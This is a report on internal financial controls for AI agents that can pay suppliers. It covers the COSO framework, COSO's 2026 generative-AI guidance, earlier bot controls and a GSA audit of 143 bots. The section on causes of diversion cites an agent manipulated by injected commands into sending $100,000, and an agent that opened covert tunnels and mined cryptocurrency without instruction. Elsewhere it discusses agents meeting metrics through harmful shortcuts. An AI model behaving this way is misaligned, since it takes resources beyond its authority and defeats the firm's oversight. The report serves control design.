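# Internal financial controls for AI agents that can spend money

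## How firms control payments, and what changes when an AI agent makes them

Internal financial controls are the rules, checks and records a firm uses to make sure its money goes only where it has agreed to send it. Examples include requiring a second signature on large payments and comparing the firm's books with its bank statement each month. Accountants designed most of these controls to guard against mistakes and theft by employees, and later adapted them to software that follows fixed instructions.

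Some firms now give part of this work to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In a finance department, one of those tools may send money. An agent has spending authority if it can commit or pay the firm's money without asking again for each payment. The danger is diversion, where the firm's money goes to a payee or purpose the firm did not authorize. Diversion includes mistakes, such as paying the same bill twice, as well as theft.

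US firms and their auditors mostly use the definition of internal control from COSO, a committee of accounting and finance associations whose framework has five components. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents US audit firms, quotes the definition as "a process, effected by an entity's board of directors, management, and other personnel" to give reasonable assurance about operations, reporting and compliance. Reasonable assurance means high confidence, not certainty, so a firm with good controls can still lose some money. The definition also assumes that people carry out the process. Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the part that concerns the reliability of the published accounts, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires US public companies to assess it.

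### One invoice, from order to bank statement

Suppose a firm orders 40 chairs at $100 each, and the supplier delivers 38 but bills for 40. The table follows that order through the firm. The steps up to payment come from GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide for federal agencies from the audit office of the US Congress. Companies use much the same sequence. The vendor master file in the table is the firm's list of approved payees and their bank details.

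| Step | What happens | Control | Loss it guards against | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | A manager approves $4,000 for a supplier on the vendor master file | Purchase authorization | Purchases nobody needs, invented suppliers | Preventive |
| Receipt of goods | The warehouse counts 38 chairs and writes a receiving report | Independent count | Payment for missing or faulty goods | Preventive |
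| Invoice | A clerk compares order, receiving report and invoice, and cuts the bill to $3,800 | Three-way match | Overbilling, duplicate invoices | Preventive |
| Approval | Someone with enough authority agrees to the payment | Approval limits, with dual authorization (two approvers) for large sums | Improper payments with tidy paperwork | Preventive |
| Payment | The firm sends $3,800 to the account in the vendor master file | Restricted access to the bank system and to payees' details | Money sent to the wrong account | Preventive |
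| Ledger entry | A bookkeeper who cannot make payments records the $3,800 | Separate record-keeping | Concealment of a bad payment | Preventive |
| Bank reconciliation | Another employee compares the ledger with the bank statement and explains every difference | Reconciliation | Unrecorded payments, altered amounts | Detective |

Preventive controls stop a bad payment before the money leaves, and detective controls find it afterwards. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) prioritizes preventive controls. A firm that discovers a bad transfer a month later has to recover the money from whoever received it.

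The main control on an ordinary invoice is the three-way match. In the procedure GAO describes, an official in the unit that ordered or received the goods first confirms that they arrived and met the specification. The examiner checks that the documents carry this approval and performs the match by comparing the description of the goods, the quantities ordered, received and billed, and the unit prices. The examiner then adjusts the bill to what the agency accepted. Finally, a certifying officer authorizes payment after establishing that the law permits it, that funds are available and that the arithmetic is right. Under certain circumstances that officer is personally liable for a wrong payment, which is a reason to check carefully, but an AI agent cannot carry any such liability.

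These steps offer little protection without segregation of duties, which means splitting request, approval, payment and recording so that no single party can complete and hide a transaction. A clerk who could add a supplier, sign for deliveries and release payments could produce three matching documents for chairs that never existed. An agent with tools for all those steps is in the same position. In *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls*, Palacio applies this rule to AI and argues that no AI system should set its own objectives, approve its own actions or validate its own outputs. The piece is an opinion column by a county government's IT analyst. It doesn't test the argument, and it leaves open whether a second agent could do the approving. Management override is a known weakness even when duties are well segregated, because senior staff can use their authority to bypass controls that work against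 everyone else.

Organizations stopped examining every invoice long before AI. In the 1960s, US agencies began checking a random sample of small invoices, and by 2000 they could do this for invoices up to $2,500. GAO accepted the practice where the cost of examining the sample, plus the projected losses from errors in the unexamined invoices, was less than the cost of examining everything. For invoices up to $25,000, agencies could also use "fast pay", authorizing payment before verifying delivery. They could do so only where distance and poor communications made earlier confirmation impractical, and only with suppliers that had a good record and had agreed to replace faulty goods. Fast pay replaces a preventive control with a detective one, which is tolerable because the supplier will still be available to correct problems. A firm that lets an agent pay small invoices without human approval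 makes a similar tradeoff, but it doesn't always have suppliers it can rely on to correct problems afterward.

### The example firm

This report illustrates these arrangements with an invented company, called the example firm. It has revenue of $400 million and pre-tax income of $40 million, and it receives 60,000 supplier invoices a year worth $240 million. An AI agent pays the 48,000 invoices of up to $5,000 without human approval. These payments total about $4 million a month and are subject to a daily cap of $250,000. One person approves each payment of $5,000 to $50,000, and two people approve anything larger. Employees maintain the vendor master file and set the agent's limits.

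The agent therefore handles 80% of the invoices and 20% of the money. Over 250 working days, it pays an average of 192 invoices a day, worth $192,000. The cap has to be higher than that average, or the agent would stall on busy days. Because it is $58,000 higher, that much more could leave the firm on an average day before the cap stopped any payments. Human approvers decide on the remaining 12,000 invoices, which average $16,000 each, at an average of 48 a day.

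### How much authority firms have handed over

A firm can delegate payments to an agent to three degrees. At the lowest, the agent proposes a payment and a person releases the money. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* describes an accounts payable agent (accounts payable is the function that pays suppliers) that reconciles invoices and flags discrepancies but has no authority to release funds without escalation. At the second degree, the agent pays within limits, as it does at the example firm. Nobody reviews the individual payments, so the limits have to replace the approver's check. At the highest degree, the agent also sets limits or adds payees, so it can change the controls meant to restrict it. Lagonsin's *Finance leaders back AI spending in accounts payable* (2026) describes a comparable range that Basware, a seller of accounts payable software,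 offers its customers, from an advisory role through a collaborative one to a more autonomous one.

An AI agent may be able to do more than the firm realizes. For example, an agent may be told to pay only approved suppliers but have a login that can edit the supplier list, which lets it add payees. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish an agent's system access from its actual authority, and to back written instructions with technical safeguards such as permissions and approval gates.

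Surveys from 2026 show that finance departments use agents widely, but they provide much less evidence on whether those agents make payments. KPMG's *Global AI in Finance 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,013 senior leaders at large firms in March, and 537 of them (53%) said their finance function was at the scaling stage or beyond with agentic AI. That figure covers forecasting and planning as well as payments, and KPMG notes that technology and financial services firms are overrepresented in the sample. A third of respondents were adding human oversight in response to concerns about AI.

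Forrester, a research firm, ran a more relevant survey of 1,279 finance decision-makers in February and March 2026, commissioned by Airwallex, which sells payment services to businesses. On average, respondents said that AI supported 63% of core finance workflows in simple or pre-configured tasks and executed 11% autonomously with minimal human input. They expected the autonomous share to reach 16% within a year. A finance director at a British travel technology company told Forrester about accounts payable bots that read partners' emails, look up documents in the accounting system and reply, though staff still make a final check.

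Other figures vary widely. In research that Basware commissioned, 67% of 231 finance and accounts payable decision-makers said their teams used AI in targeted payables tasks, and 39% said they were ready to scale it, as Lagonsin reported in July 2026. In another vendor's survey, covered in the Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic AI is handling more finance work*, 79% of 100 chief financial officers said agentic tools handled at least a quarter of their accounting and finance workload. Their companies had revenue of $50 million to $500 million, the example firm's size, and 86% of the officers said their teams had encountered inaccurate or hallucinated (model-invented) data. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Treasuries Are Slow to Adopt AI, Survey Finds* (2026) describes much lower use, based on a February report by Crisil Coalition Greenwich on more than 100 global companies. Fewer than 10% of their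 treasury teams, which manage a company's cash, used AI for core functions, and half had not started using it.

Much of the spread in these figures comes from the verbs the surveys use. An agent can "handle" an invoice just by reading it and typing the amount into a form. Only one survey here asked about permission to execute transactions. *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* (PYMNTS Intelligence, 2025) reports that none of the 60 chief financial officers telephoned in July 2025 was ready to grant substantial or full autonomy, and only five (8.3%) would allow even a moderate level. Attitudes have probably loosened since, but the example firm, whose agent pays four invoices in five on its own, is likely ahead of most real companies in 2026, though the 2026 figures don't show by how much.

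### Three causes of diversion

A payment can go wrong through error, through manipulation by outsiders, or because the agent pursues an aim that its owner did not set. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, sort the harms of AI in roughly this way and cite a reported case of each. An agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. An attacker inserted commands into another agent, AIxbt, which then sent him $100,000. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels and mined cryptocurrency without being told to. The Alibaba case is a weaker precedent for supplier payments than the other two, because the agent took computing power and did not spend the company's money. Marino and Juels also take all three cases from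 other people's reports, and nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, whereas banks can often reverse a payment.

Manipulation by outsiders is the cause finance departments know best. More than three quarters of organizations in a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals experienced attempted or actual payments fraud, according to *What Persistent Payments Fraud Reveals* (2026), a summary by the bank Truist. The survey covered 465 US treasury practitioners in January 2026, according to The Green Sheet. The most common threat was business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a supplier or an executive and asks for a payment or a change of bank details. An agent that reads supplier email receives the same messages. Unlike a clerk, it is also exposed to prompt injection, in which text inside a document affects the model as if it were an instruction from the owner.

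An agent can pursue an unauthorized aim without malice on anyone's part. Marino and Juels describe how developers can specify an objective so badly that an agent can meet it through a harmful shortcut. For example, if developers score a payables agent on invoices cleared per hour, it might learn to approve mismatched ones. Training can also leave a model with objectives that nobody chose, and money is useful for nearly all of them. So far, the concern about agents that pay suppliers rests mostly on argument, with little direct evidence.

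Auditors have long treated error and fraud as separate problems. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US audit regulator's standard for examining internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), they assume that controls are usually more likely to miss a misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error. Someone committing fraud can study the controls and deliberately work around them.

A control that works against one cause may fail against another. The three-way match catches the two missing chairs, but it does not catch a forged email that changes the supplier's bank details, because the order, the delivery and the bill are all genuine. The firm can stop that fraud by calling the supplier, on a number it already had, before anyone edits the vendor master file. The match helps against an agent with an aim of its own only if the agent cannot write the documents being compared.

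Bank reconciliation has a similar gap. It catches payments missing from the ledger, but if the agent records $3,800 for chairs and the bank statement shows $3,800 going out, the two records match even if the money went to the wrong account, unless the reviewer also compares account numbers. The firm may not discover the loss until the real supplier asks to be paid. The daily cap limits how much the agent can spend in a day, whatever the cause, but allows any payment that stays within it.

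Random checks are much more likely to catch a widespread error than a few false invoices. Suppose an employee examines a random 40 of the 4,000 invoices that the example firm's agent pays each month. If the agent misreads a tax rule and gets 5% of all payments wrong, the chance that at least one of the 40 is wrong is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If an outsider or the agent itself instead adds ten false invoices of $5,000 each, the chance of catching any of them is about 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 10%, and they cost the firm $50,000. The firm could examine more invoices, but GAO's condition for sampling depends on projected losses, and a projection based on past honest mistakes would give the firm no reason to do so.

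## COSO's internal control framework and its 2026 guidance on generative AI

COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a private body formed in 1985. It has no legal power over companies, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accepted its internal control framework when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made public companies evaluate their controls. InsuranceNewsNet's *COSO's Internal Control Integrated Framework* quotes the SEC's final rule, under which the framework satisfies the criteria for management's annual evaluation. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* describes it as the framework companies use most for this purpose. A public company whose agent pays suppliers will therefore usually have to use COSO's framework to evaluate its controls over the agent.

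COSO published its first framework in 1992. The current version, *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), has five components and 17 principles. The table shows the eight principles most relevant to payments, with an example of each for a clerk who pays invoices.

| Component | Principle | What it means for a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | 1. Commitment to integrity and ethical values | The firm hires honest people and makes clear that it does not tolerate kickbacks |
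| Control environment | 3. Structures, authorities and responsibilities | The clerk can approve bills up to a set amount and reports to a named manager |
| Control environment | 4. Competent individuals | The firm hires people who can read a purchase order, and trains them |
| Control environment | 5. Individuals accountable for their control duties | A clerk who waves through bad invoices gets a poor review or loses the job |
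| Risk assessment | 8. Potential for fraud | The firm asks how a clerk could invent a supplier |
| Control activities | 10. Activities that reduce risks to acceptable levels | Three-way match, approval limits, segregation of duties |
| Control activities | 11. General controls over technology | Restrictions on who can log in to the payment software and who can alter it |
| Monitoring activities | 16. Ongoing or separate evaluations | Internal auditors recheck a sample of payments |

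The remaining component, information and communication, covers the quality of the records that everyone else relies on, such as the warehouse's receiving report.

COSO considers an internal control system effective only if every component and relevant principle is present in the design and functioning in practice, and the components work together. If one principle has a major deficiency, management cannot conclude that the system is effective, even if its approval limits are good. Under COSO, management chooses other control activities where segregating duties is impractical.

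### The guidance of February 2026

COSO released its guidance on generative AI, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), on February 23, 2026. Three accounting academics, a managing director at Ernst & Young and a finance director at Meta wrote it. The guidance describes how to apply the 2013 principles to systems that generate content, a category in which it includes AI agents. COSO had earlier issued similar guidance on software bots, which follow fixed rules.

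Emett and colleagues classify AI systems by what they do, because product names change too quickly to be useful. Their eight capability types are:

- extracting data
- transforming and combining data
- processing and reconciling transactions
- orchestrating workflows and carrying out tasks autonomously
- producing judgments and forecasts
- monitoring for anomalies
- retrieving and summarizing knowledge
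- collaborating with people

A single payment can involve several of these capabilities. The example firm's agent extracts the amount from a supplier's PDF, converts "2 doz." into 24 units, matches the bill to the order and decides whether to pay it or pass it to a person. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) warns that firms can miss problems in the handoffs between capabilities if they assess each one separately.

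The guidance also lists five characteristics of generative AI that affect the design of controls. Its outputs are probabilistic and can sound confident when they are wrong, so a firm should treat each one as a claim that needs evidence. It is dynamic, because models, prompts and data change often and sometimes without notice, so an annual risk assessment is too infrequent. It scales easily, so one misreading can repeat across thousands of invoices. It has a low barrier to entry, so employees can start using it without approval. Finally, it can help govern itself, for example when a second model checks the first one's output.

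Two of the capability types cover most of what a paying agent does. For one of them, automated transaction processing, Emett and colleagues list the risks of misclassified transactions, undetected exceptions, staff who both configure and review the system, and "threshold creep", in which a firm automates more and more doubtful cases. They recommend a validated confidence threshold, a queue for exceptions, and locked configurations that require approval from several parties to change. They also recommend that staff redo some reconciliations by hand. The lock protects the other controls, because anyone who can change the threshold can control which transactions a person reviews.

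Their controls for workflow orchestration and autonomous task execution are thinner. A named steward owns each workflow, staff simulate routing changes before they go live, several people approve configuration changes, and someone audits the results. Nearly all of these controls concern routing, meaning who or what receives a task next. Appendix B gives a control profile for each capability type, and its example for this type is an audit workflow that sent papers to a junior employee because of a wrong tag. The profile includes no spending cap and no limit on an agent's tools. Emett and colleagues say they leave out established technology controls, such as segregation of duties in accounting systems, so a firm might find some of those limits elsewhere.

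### Auto-posting, step by step

The guidance illustrates these controls with an agent that reconciles records. The agent posts a match to the ledger automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the item triggers no policy exception. It sends everything else to a queue with enough context for a person to decide. The firm can change the threshold only with approval from several parties, and it must log the change. It must then sample the new postings for accuracy and keep monitoring the model for changes in behavior.

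Suppose the example firm uses this design for its 4,000 small invoices a month. It first tests the threshold on 2,000 past items whose correct answers staff already know. With the threshold at 95%, the agent posts 1,800 of them and gets nine wrong, an error rate of 0.5%. In a normal month, it would then post 3,600 items, about 18 of them wrongly, and leave 400 for staff. With the threshold at 90%, the agent posts 1,900 of the test items and gets 19 wrong, or 1%. In a normal month, it would then post 3,800 items, about 38 of them wrongly, and leave 200 for staff. Lowering the threshold halves the queue for staff and roughly doubles the errors. A manager with a backlog might well accept that trade, which is a good reason to require other people's approval before the threshold is lowered.

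The example is about bookkeeping, though, and a bookkeeper can reverse a wrong entry. If the firm let its agent pay invoices by the same rule, money would go out with each mistake. If invoices averaged $1,000, the errors would affect about $18,000 in payments a month at the stricter threshold and $38,000 at the looser one. Many of the errors would probably be small overpayments, so the firm would lose less than that.

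These estimates also hold only if future invoices resemble the test items. The three-way match misses a forged change of bank details, and the confidence score may stay high too. The firm also has to decide what computes the score, because if the model reports its own confidence, text hidden in an invoice could influence both the decision and the score. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper by the consultancy Uniqus Consultech on applying COSO's principles to finance agents, offers a safer design. A separate fixed-rule routine performs the three-way match, and the agent cannot authorize the release of the payment.

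How much evidence the firm must keep depends on whether management uses the AI's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting works, which Emett and colleagues call AI reliance. In their example, AI matches journal entries to supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. Management does not rely on AI if the system only suggests matches and the person responsible for the control redoes all or a sample of them and documents the review. When management relies on AI, the firm has to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples, record how it resolved exceptions and keep enough evidence to support the control. It may need less evidence otherwise.

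That boundary is loose when the sample is small. If the example firm's agent only suggested matches, an employee who redid 40 of the 4,000 matches each month could claim non-reliance, even though nobody had looked at the other 3,960. KPMG calls AI reliance an emerging topic and notes that the guidance sets out what a reliable state requires but not how to achieve it.

### Controls written for people

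COSO wrote its framework for controls that people carry out, so several of its principles depend on traits that employees usually have and an AI agent may lack.

Integrity matters because no firm checks every payment, so it relies on clerks to act honestly when nobody is checking. Under Principle 1, Emett and colleagues propose an acceptable use policy that tells staff what data they cannot enter, which uses are prohibited and what the firm expects on bias and transparency. The policy binds the employees who use the agent, but it gives the firm little reason to trust the agent's conduct in unchecked cases. The model's training is the nearest equivalent to a clerk's character, and a firm that buys its model sees little of that training. Emett and colleagues list limited visibility into a vendor's training data and updates as a risk.

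Accountability is even harder to transfer to an agent. COSO's material on Principle 5 describes bonuses tied to a company's values, disciplinary action, and finance managers who must certify the absence of fraud to the chief financial officer. An agent has no salary to lose, and its signature on a certificate would be worthless. Uniqus Consultech states that agents cannot be accountable and that their owners must answer for the outcomes. Emett and colleagues likewise assign each AI system a named human owner, who has the authority to change it and is responsible for what it does, and the firm sets consequences for negligent oversight.

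Naming an owner for the agent provides some accountability, because someone then has to explain a bad payment, fix its cause and perhaps face discipline. But accountability also works by deterrence. A clerk who considers paying a false invoice knows that discovery could end their career, and the agent has no such fear. The owner's fear of consequences affects the agent only through the limits and checks the owner builds. The owner can't realistically review every payment. At two minutes each, the agent's 192 invoices a day would take 6.4 hours, and the firm would have saved little by delegating them. If the owner has neither the time to read exception reports nor the power to switch the agent off, naming an owner mostly just determines who will be blamed for a bad payment.

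Fraud assessment has a similar problem. Under Principle 8, COSO asks firms to consider incentives and pressures, opportunities, and attitudes and rationalizations. FEI Daily's *Better Get Brisk Assessing Your Fraud Risk* traces these factors to the "fraud triangle" of the criminologist Donald Cressey. Opportunity applies readily to agents, since a firm can establish whether an agent can edit the vendor master file. But an agent has no personal debts and does not need to justify a theft to itself. Its closest equivalent to pressure is its target, such as the number of invoices cleared per hour. COSO already advises boards to check whether performance measures lead people to bypass controls, and that advice would also suit agents. Emett and colleagues call for clear objectives and success criteria for each use of AI, but they do not ask whether an agent could meet those criteria through a harmful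 shortcut.

Controls over competence are in some ways better for an agent than for an employee, because a firm can make an agent process the same 2,000 invoices before every software update, which it could not do with a clerk. Unlike a clerk's ability to read a purchase order, however, an agent's performance can change overnight if the vendor updates the model. The guidance on Principle 4 deals with training employees. For the agent itself, Emett and colleagues rely on change control and monitoring, in which the firm treats models and prompts as controlled settings, tests changes independently and tracks accuracy afterward. Uniqus Consultech adds that a firm should keep some test cases hidden from developers and run the agent alongside the existing process before it touches the ledger.

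The firm still has to notice the change. In one case in the guidance, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The tool was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. A vendor's update to the text-recognition software later reduced its accuracy, and the team reversed the update within 24 hours after quarterly monitoring flagged the drop. The example firm's agent would pay about $12 million between two quarterly checks. Emett and colleagues recommend continuous or near-continuous monitoring in general, and the case for it is strong for payments. Even then, accuracy tests measure whether an agent can do the work, so an agent with some reason not to do it properly could still pass them.

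Reviewers also need evidence they can understand. For processes with a significant impact, Emett and colleagues want enough information for an investigation, such as logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, model versions and plugins. Such logs are far more complete than the records most clerks leave. They show what the agent did but may not show why, and Emett and colleagues acknowledge that opaque reasoning makes validation harder. The agent's own explanation is not sufficient evidence. Uniqus Consultech points out that an agent that both prepares a reconciliation and drafts the review memo is producing evidence about its own work. The consultancy recommends independent recalculation where possible and, for significant judgments, a reviewer who writes down what they expect before reading the agent's rationale. Clerks can write misleading memos too, but a manager questioning a clerk can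 draw on long experience of how people behave when they have something to hide, and managers have much less experience with agents.

### Agents with aims of their own

COSO holds that its framework still applies and that only the way it is applied changes. Emett and colleagues write that generative AI leaves the foundation as it was and "changes the terrain on which the foundation is built." There is a good case for this view, since the framework does not prescribe any particular technology, and named owners, test sets and locked settings are all recognizable ways to apply its principles. Others who see serious problems with existing practice agree. Uniqus Consultech argues that agents challenge four assumptions behind traditional controls, including that systems behave deterministically, but still calls the framework sound. The Texas Society of CPAs' *Considering Recent COSO Guidance* also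 considers it applicable, although firms have often applied it to repeatable systems that follow defined logic.

The guidance is weaker on agents that pursue aims their owners did not set. When COSO announced it, the committee's chair, Lucia Wind, warned that generative AI can be confidently wrong, easily manipulated or deployed outside formal oversight. The guidance itself lists seven risks: data quality, reliability, explainability, security and privacy, bias, dependence on vendors, and governance. Neither her warning nor the list describes an agent that pursues aims of its own.

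The rest of the document adds little. Under Principle 8, Emett and colleagues mention that agents introduce authorization risks, "excessive agency" and insecure interfaces. They do not define excessive agency, a term security specialists use for software that has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Excessive agency would make any failure worse, including one that began with the agent's own aims. But Emett and colleagues then ask how such threats "could be exploited internally or externally", which suggests they have in mind a person exploiting the agent.

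Appendix B does not use the phrase. Its transaction processing profile says firms should consider fraud through malicious configuration changes, which again suggests a person tampering with the system. The workflow orchestration profile comes closest, because it calls for firms to assess conflicts of duties that AI decisions introduce, but the risks it lists are faulty logic, unapproved changes, routing rules that breach segregation of duties, and a lack of transparency. Investigations have the same gap. The root causes that Emett and colleagues add under Principle 17, which covers deficiencies, are configuration errors, retrieval problems, prompt design, poor data, and changes to models or by vendors. None of these describes an agent that redirected payments for its own ends, so an investigator would have to record such a case under something like prompt design.

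How much this omission matters depends on the control. A locked threshold or a second person's approval can stop a payment regardless of why the agent attempted it. Uniqus Consultech's rule that an agent's login must not be able to edit the vendor master file can do the same. Confidence thresholds and accuracy samples are less useful because they are designed to catch mistakes, and an agent with its own aim could submit invoices that match perfectly. A firm that followed the guidance closely would gain some protection against such an agent but would not have tested whether that protection worked.

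The list of risks in COSO's 2026 guidance should not be treated as complete. KPMG describes the document as guidance on applying the 2013 framework, not an update to the framework or a full set of risks or controls. Deloitte advises firms not to treat it as a prescriptive rulebook. COSO said in 2013 that no past or future guidance would take precedence over the framework. A firm could therefore adopt every control in the 2026 guidance and still have an ineffective system, because the test is whether the 2013 components and principles are present and functioning. Management could use Principle 8, which covers fraud risk, to consider an agent's own aims. But fraud ordinarily involves an intent to deceive, and it is unclear whether an agent that has learned a harmful shortcut has that intent.

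COSO has added deliberate wrongdoing to its framework before. According to *Joining Forces to Manage Fraud Risk*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), the 1992 framework concentrated on errors and misstatements and did not explicitly focus on fraud. Many users were surprised when the 2013 revision added Principle 8, on fraud risk, even though the Treadway Commission, from which COSO takes its name, had studied fraudulent financial reporting in the 1980s. There is much less evidence that AI agents divert company payments for their own ends than there was of fraud then, so COSO has less reason to add a principle now. Until it does, a firm that takes the risk seriously will have to include it in its own fraud assessment.

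## Software bots in finance departments before AI agents

Finance departments were automating routine work well before AI agents arrived. One common method was robotic process automation (RPA), in which a script, or bot, operates other programs through their screens as an employee would. It logs in, copies figures from one window to another, fills in forms and sends emails. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020) compares RPA to an Excel macro that can work across a whole computer. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, founded the Community of Practice as a network of federal staff.

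A bot follows fixed rules. Deloitte's *Refocus your robotic process automation lens* says that bots, unlike AI, cannot learn from patterns in data or make judgments. Bots use the same screens as the staff, so a firm can add them without rebuilding its accounting software, and employees outside the IT department can build them. An attended bot works alongside an employee and usually uses that employee's login, while an unattended bot runs on a schedule with its own login.

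### How a payables bot works

Suppose the example firm used an unattended bot for its small invoices before it bought the agent. A typical run might go like this:

1. At 6 a.m., scheduling software starts the bot, which logs in to the accounting system.
2. The bot opens the first invoice and copies the supplier number, order number, quantity and price from fixed places on the form.
3. It opens the purchase order and the receiving report and compares them with the invoice.
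4. If everything agrees, the supplier is on the vendor master file and the total is no more than $5,000, the bot adds the invoice to the day's payment batch.
5. If any test fails, it sends the invoice to an exception queue, with a code for the reason, and an employee deals with it.
6. It logs what it did and opens the next invoice.
7. When the bot has finished, an employee reviews the batch and releases the payments.

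The bot would send the bill for 40 chairs to the exception queue because the warehouse counted only 38. It could not reduce the bill to $3,800 unless someone had written a rule for short deliveries. It would also reject "2 doz." as a quantity, whereas the agent can convert it to 24. This rigidity makes work for staff but protects the firm, because instructions hidden in an invoice have no effect on a script that only copies numbers from fixed positions.

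In its guide, the Federal RPA Community of Practice argues that, from a strict compliance standpoint, bots are less risky than people because they can only do what someone programmed them to do. However, programmers make mistakes, and a bot repeats them quickly. The group also warns that one bot can process tens of thousands of transactions in a batch, and that an agency could program bots to authorize millions or billions of dollars. It recommends human approval for types of transactions where the possible loss outweighs the time saved.

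### The controls that grew up around bots

COSO published guidance on bots before its 2026 guidance on generative AI. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) lists 14 control requirements, from checking whether existing software could do the job to backing up the bot's code. The table combines the most relevant of these with federal practice and applies them to the payables bot.

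| Control | What it means for the payables bot | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A central list shows the bot's purpose, version and location and who is responsible for it, and staff check the list against the bots actually running | A forgotten bot keeps running unsupervised |
| Named owner | An executive is accountable for the bot, and a custodian oversees it from day to day | Nobody follows up its errors |
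| Separate identity | The bot has its own account, not an employee's or a shared one | The log does not show who or what made an entry |
| Least privilege | The account can read orders and add invoices to a batch but cannot edit the vendor master file | Anyone who took over the account could add a false supplier |
| Change control | Different people write, test and install each new version | A developer could add a rule that pays their own company |
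| Exception queue | An employee decides on invoices that fail a test | The bot pays doubtful bills or drops valid ones |
| Removal of access | When the firm retires the bot, it closes the account and ends staff access | Old logins still open the firm's systems |

These controls treat the bot as a tool that people might misuse, because a script has no aims of its own. The Federal RPA Community of Practice wants three distinct parties to develop, test and operate each bot, and it wants the administrator who runs the bot to have no access to the system where developers edit the code. A developer who could change the payables bot unsupervised could influence 4,000 invoices a month without approving any of them.

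According to GSA's *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2023), the agency's policy on bots, each unattended bot runs under a non-human account whose password changes frequently. Bots that need the same permissions can share an account, which reduces administrative work but makes it harder to tell from the account name which bot did what. A bot with more than a standard user's permissions must have a separate account. Before approving a bot with its own account, security staff review a video of the process and an extract of the bot's workflow to check exactly which permissions it needs.

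Retiring bots gets much less attention. Eulerich and colleagues list 14 requirements, none of which deals specifically with shutting a bot down, although their checklist includes a question about whether the firm regularly reviews access permissions.

### An audit of 143 bots

GSA should have been better prepared than most organizations to control its bots. Its chief financial officer chaired the network that wrote the 2020 guide, and his office built the bots for every part of the agency except the IT department's infrastructure office. From October 2022 to March 2024, the GSA Office of Inspector General audited the bot program to see whether it followed federal and agency security rules, and reported the results in *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024).

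In December 2022, GSA had 119 active bots and 24 retired ones. The auditors selected 20 active bots, which used 16 computer systems, and read the security plans for those systems. They chose the sample by judgment, so the results may not represent all 21 systems that bots used. They also examined the access records of all 24 retired bots.

GSA's policy had required three kinds of monitoring, and the program had completed none of them:

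- **Baseline monitoring** would have alerted managers if a bot read, wrote or moved more data than it should. The program never developed the ability to do it.
- **Weekly log reviews** were the job of the custodians who ran the bots, but nobody had given them access to the logs.
- **Annual reviews** were supposed to decide whether each bot could stay in use.

Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023, during the audit, GSA issued a revised policy without them. The revised policy's version history lists clearer documentation requirements and an update to match newer federal standards, but not the removal of monitoring. The policy still has a "Bot Annual Review" section, but it mostly requires a review of privacy documents. Developers still describe a bot's expected behavior "where possible and practical", but the policy no longer requires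 anyone to monitor the bot against that description.

The log reviews were probably realistic. GSA had claimed that its bots freed more than 240,000 work hours a year. At half an hour each, weekly reviews of 119 bots would take about 3,100 hours a year, just over 1% of that saving. A separate 2023 audit by the inspector general found the claimed saving unreliable because GSA had not confirmed the hours with the bots' users. Even if the true saving was only a tenth as large, the reviews would have used about 13% of it. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* later found that the agency had corrected the problems with its savings claims.

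The security plans were also out of date. None of the 16 plans described bot access as the policy required, seven did not mention bots at all, and ten did not list and authorize the bots' non-human accounts. When the auditors pointed this out, GSA turned the requirement to update the plans into "suggested actions".

The worst results concerned retired bots. GSA had assigned 56 custodians to them, and 55 kept their access for more than 14 days after the bot's retirement. Seven people kept access for almost ten months to a retired bot that had handled social security numbers. Eight custodians still had access when the auditors checked, and GSA then promptly removed it. The program's director said that GSA had not removed access for any of the 13 developers, and that the program had no removal process because nobody had considered bot retirement when setting up the program.

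GSA agreed with all seven recommendations but disputed parts of the finding. It argued that its access policy required staff only to notify account managers within 14 days, and that it disabled the bots themselves promptly. The first argument is a fair reading of the policy as the auditors describe it, so the figure of 55 out of 56 may overstate the breach, but a ten-month delay is hard to defend on either reading. GSA promised to restore the requirement that security plans cover bots.

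Progress since then has been slow. GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026) shows that four of the seven recommendations were still open on March 31, 2026, and that the deadline had moved from July 2025 to August 31, 2026. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists the same four, which call for a full assessment of the bot policy, a way to enforce it, and two reviews of the security plans. The recommendation on removing access is no longer on either list.

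The audit reports no theft, wrongful payment or data leak. It tested compliance with security rules, so it gives little indication of how often weak controls over bots cost an organization money.

### What carries over to AI agents

A firm can list its agents, name an owner for each and give each one a separate account, much as it does for bots. These controls may matter more for agents, because an investigator has to establish which agent made a payment before asking why. When a firm retires an agent, it can remove access for the agent's account and for the employees who could use it, as it does with bots.

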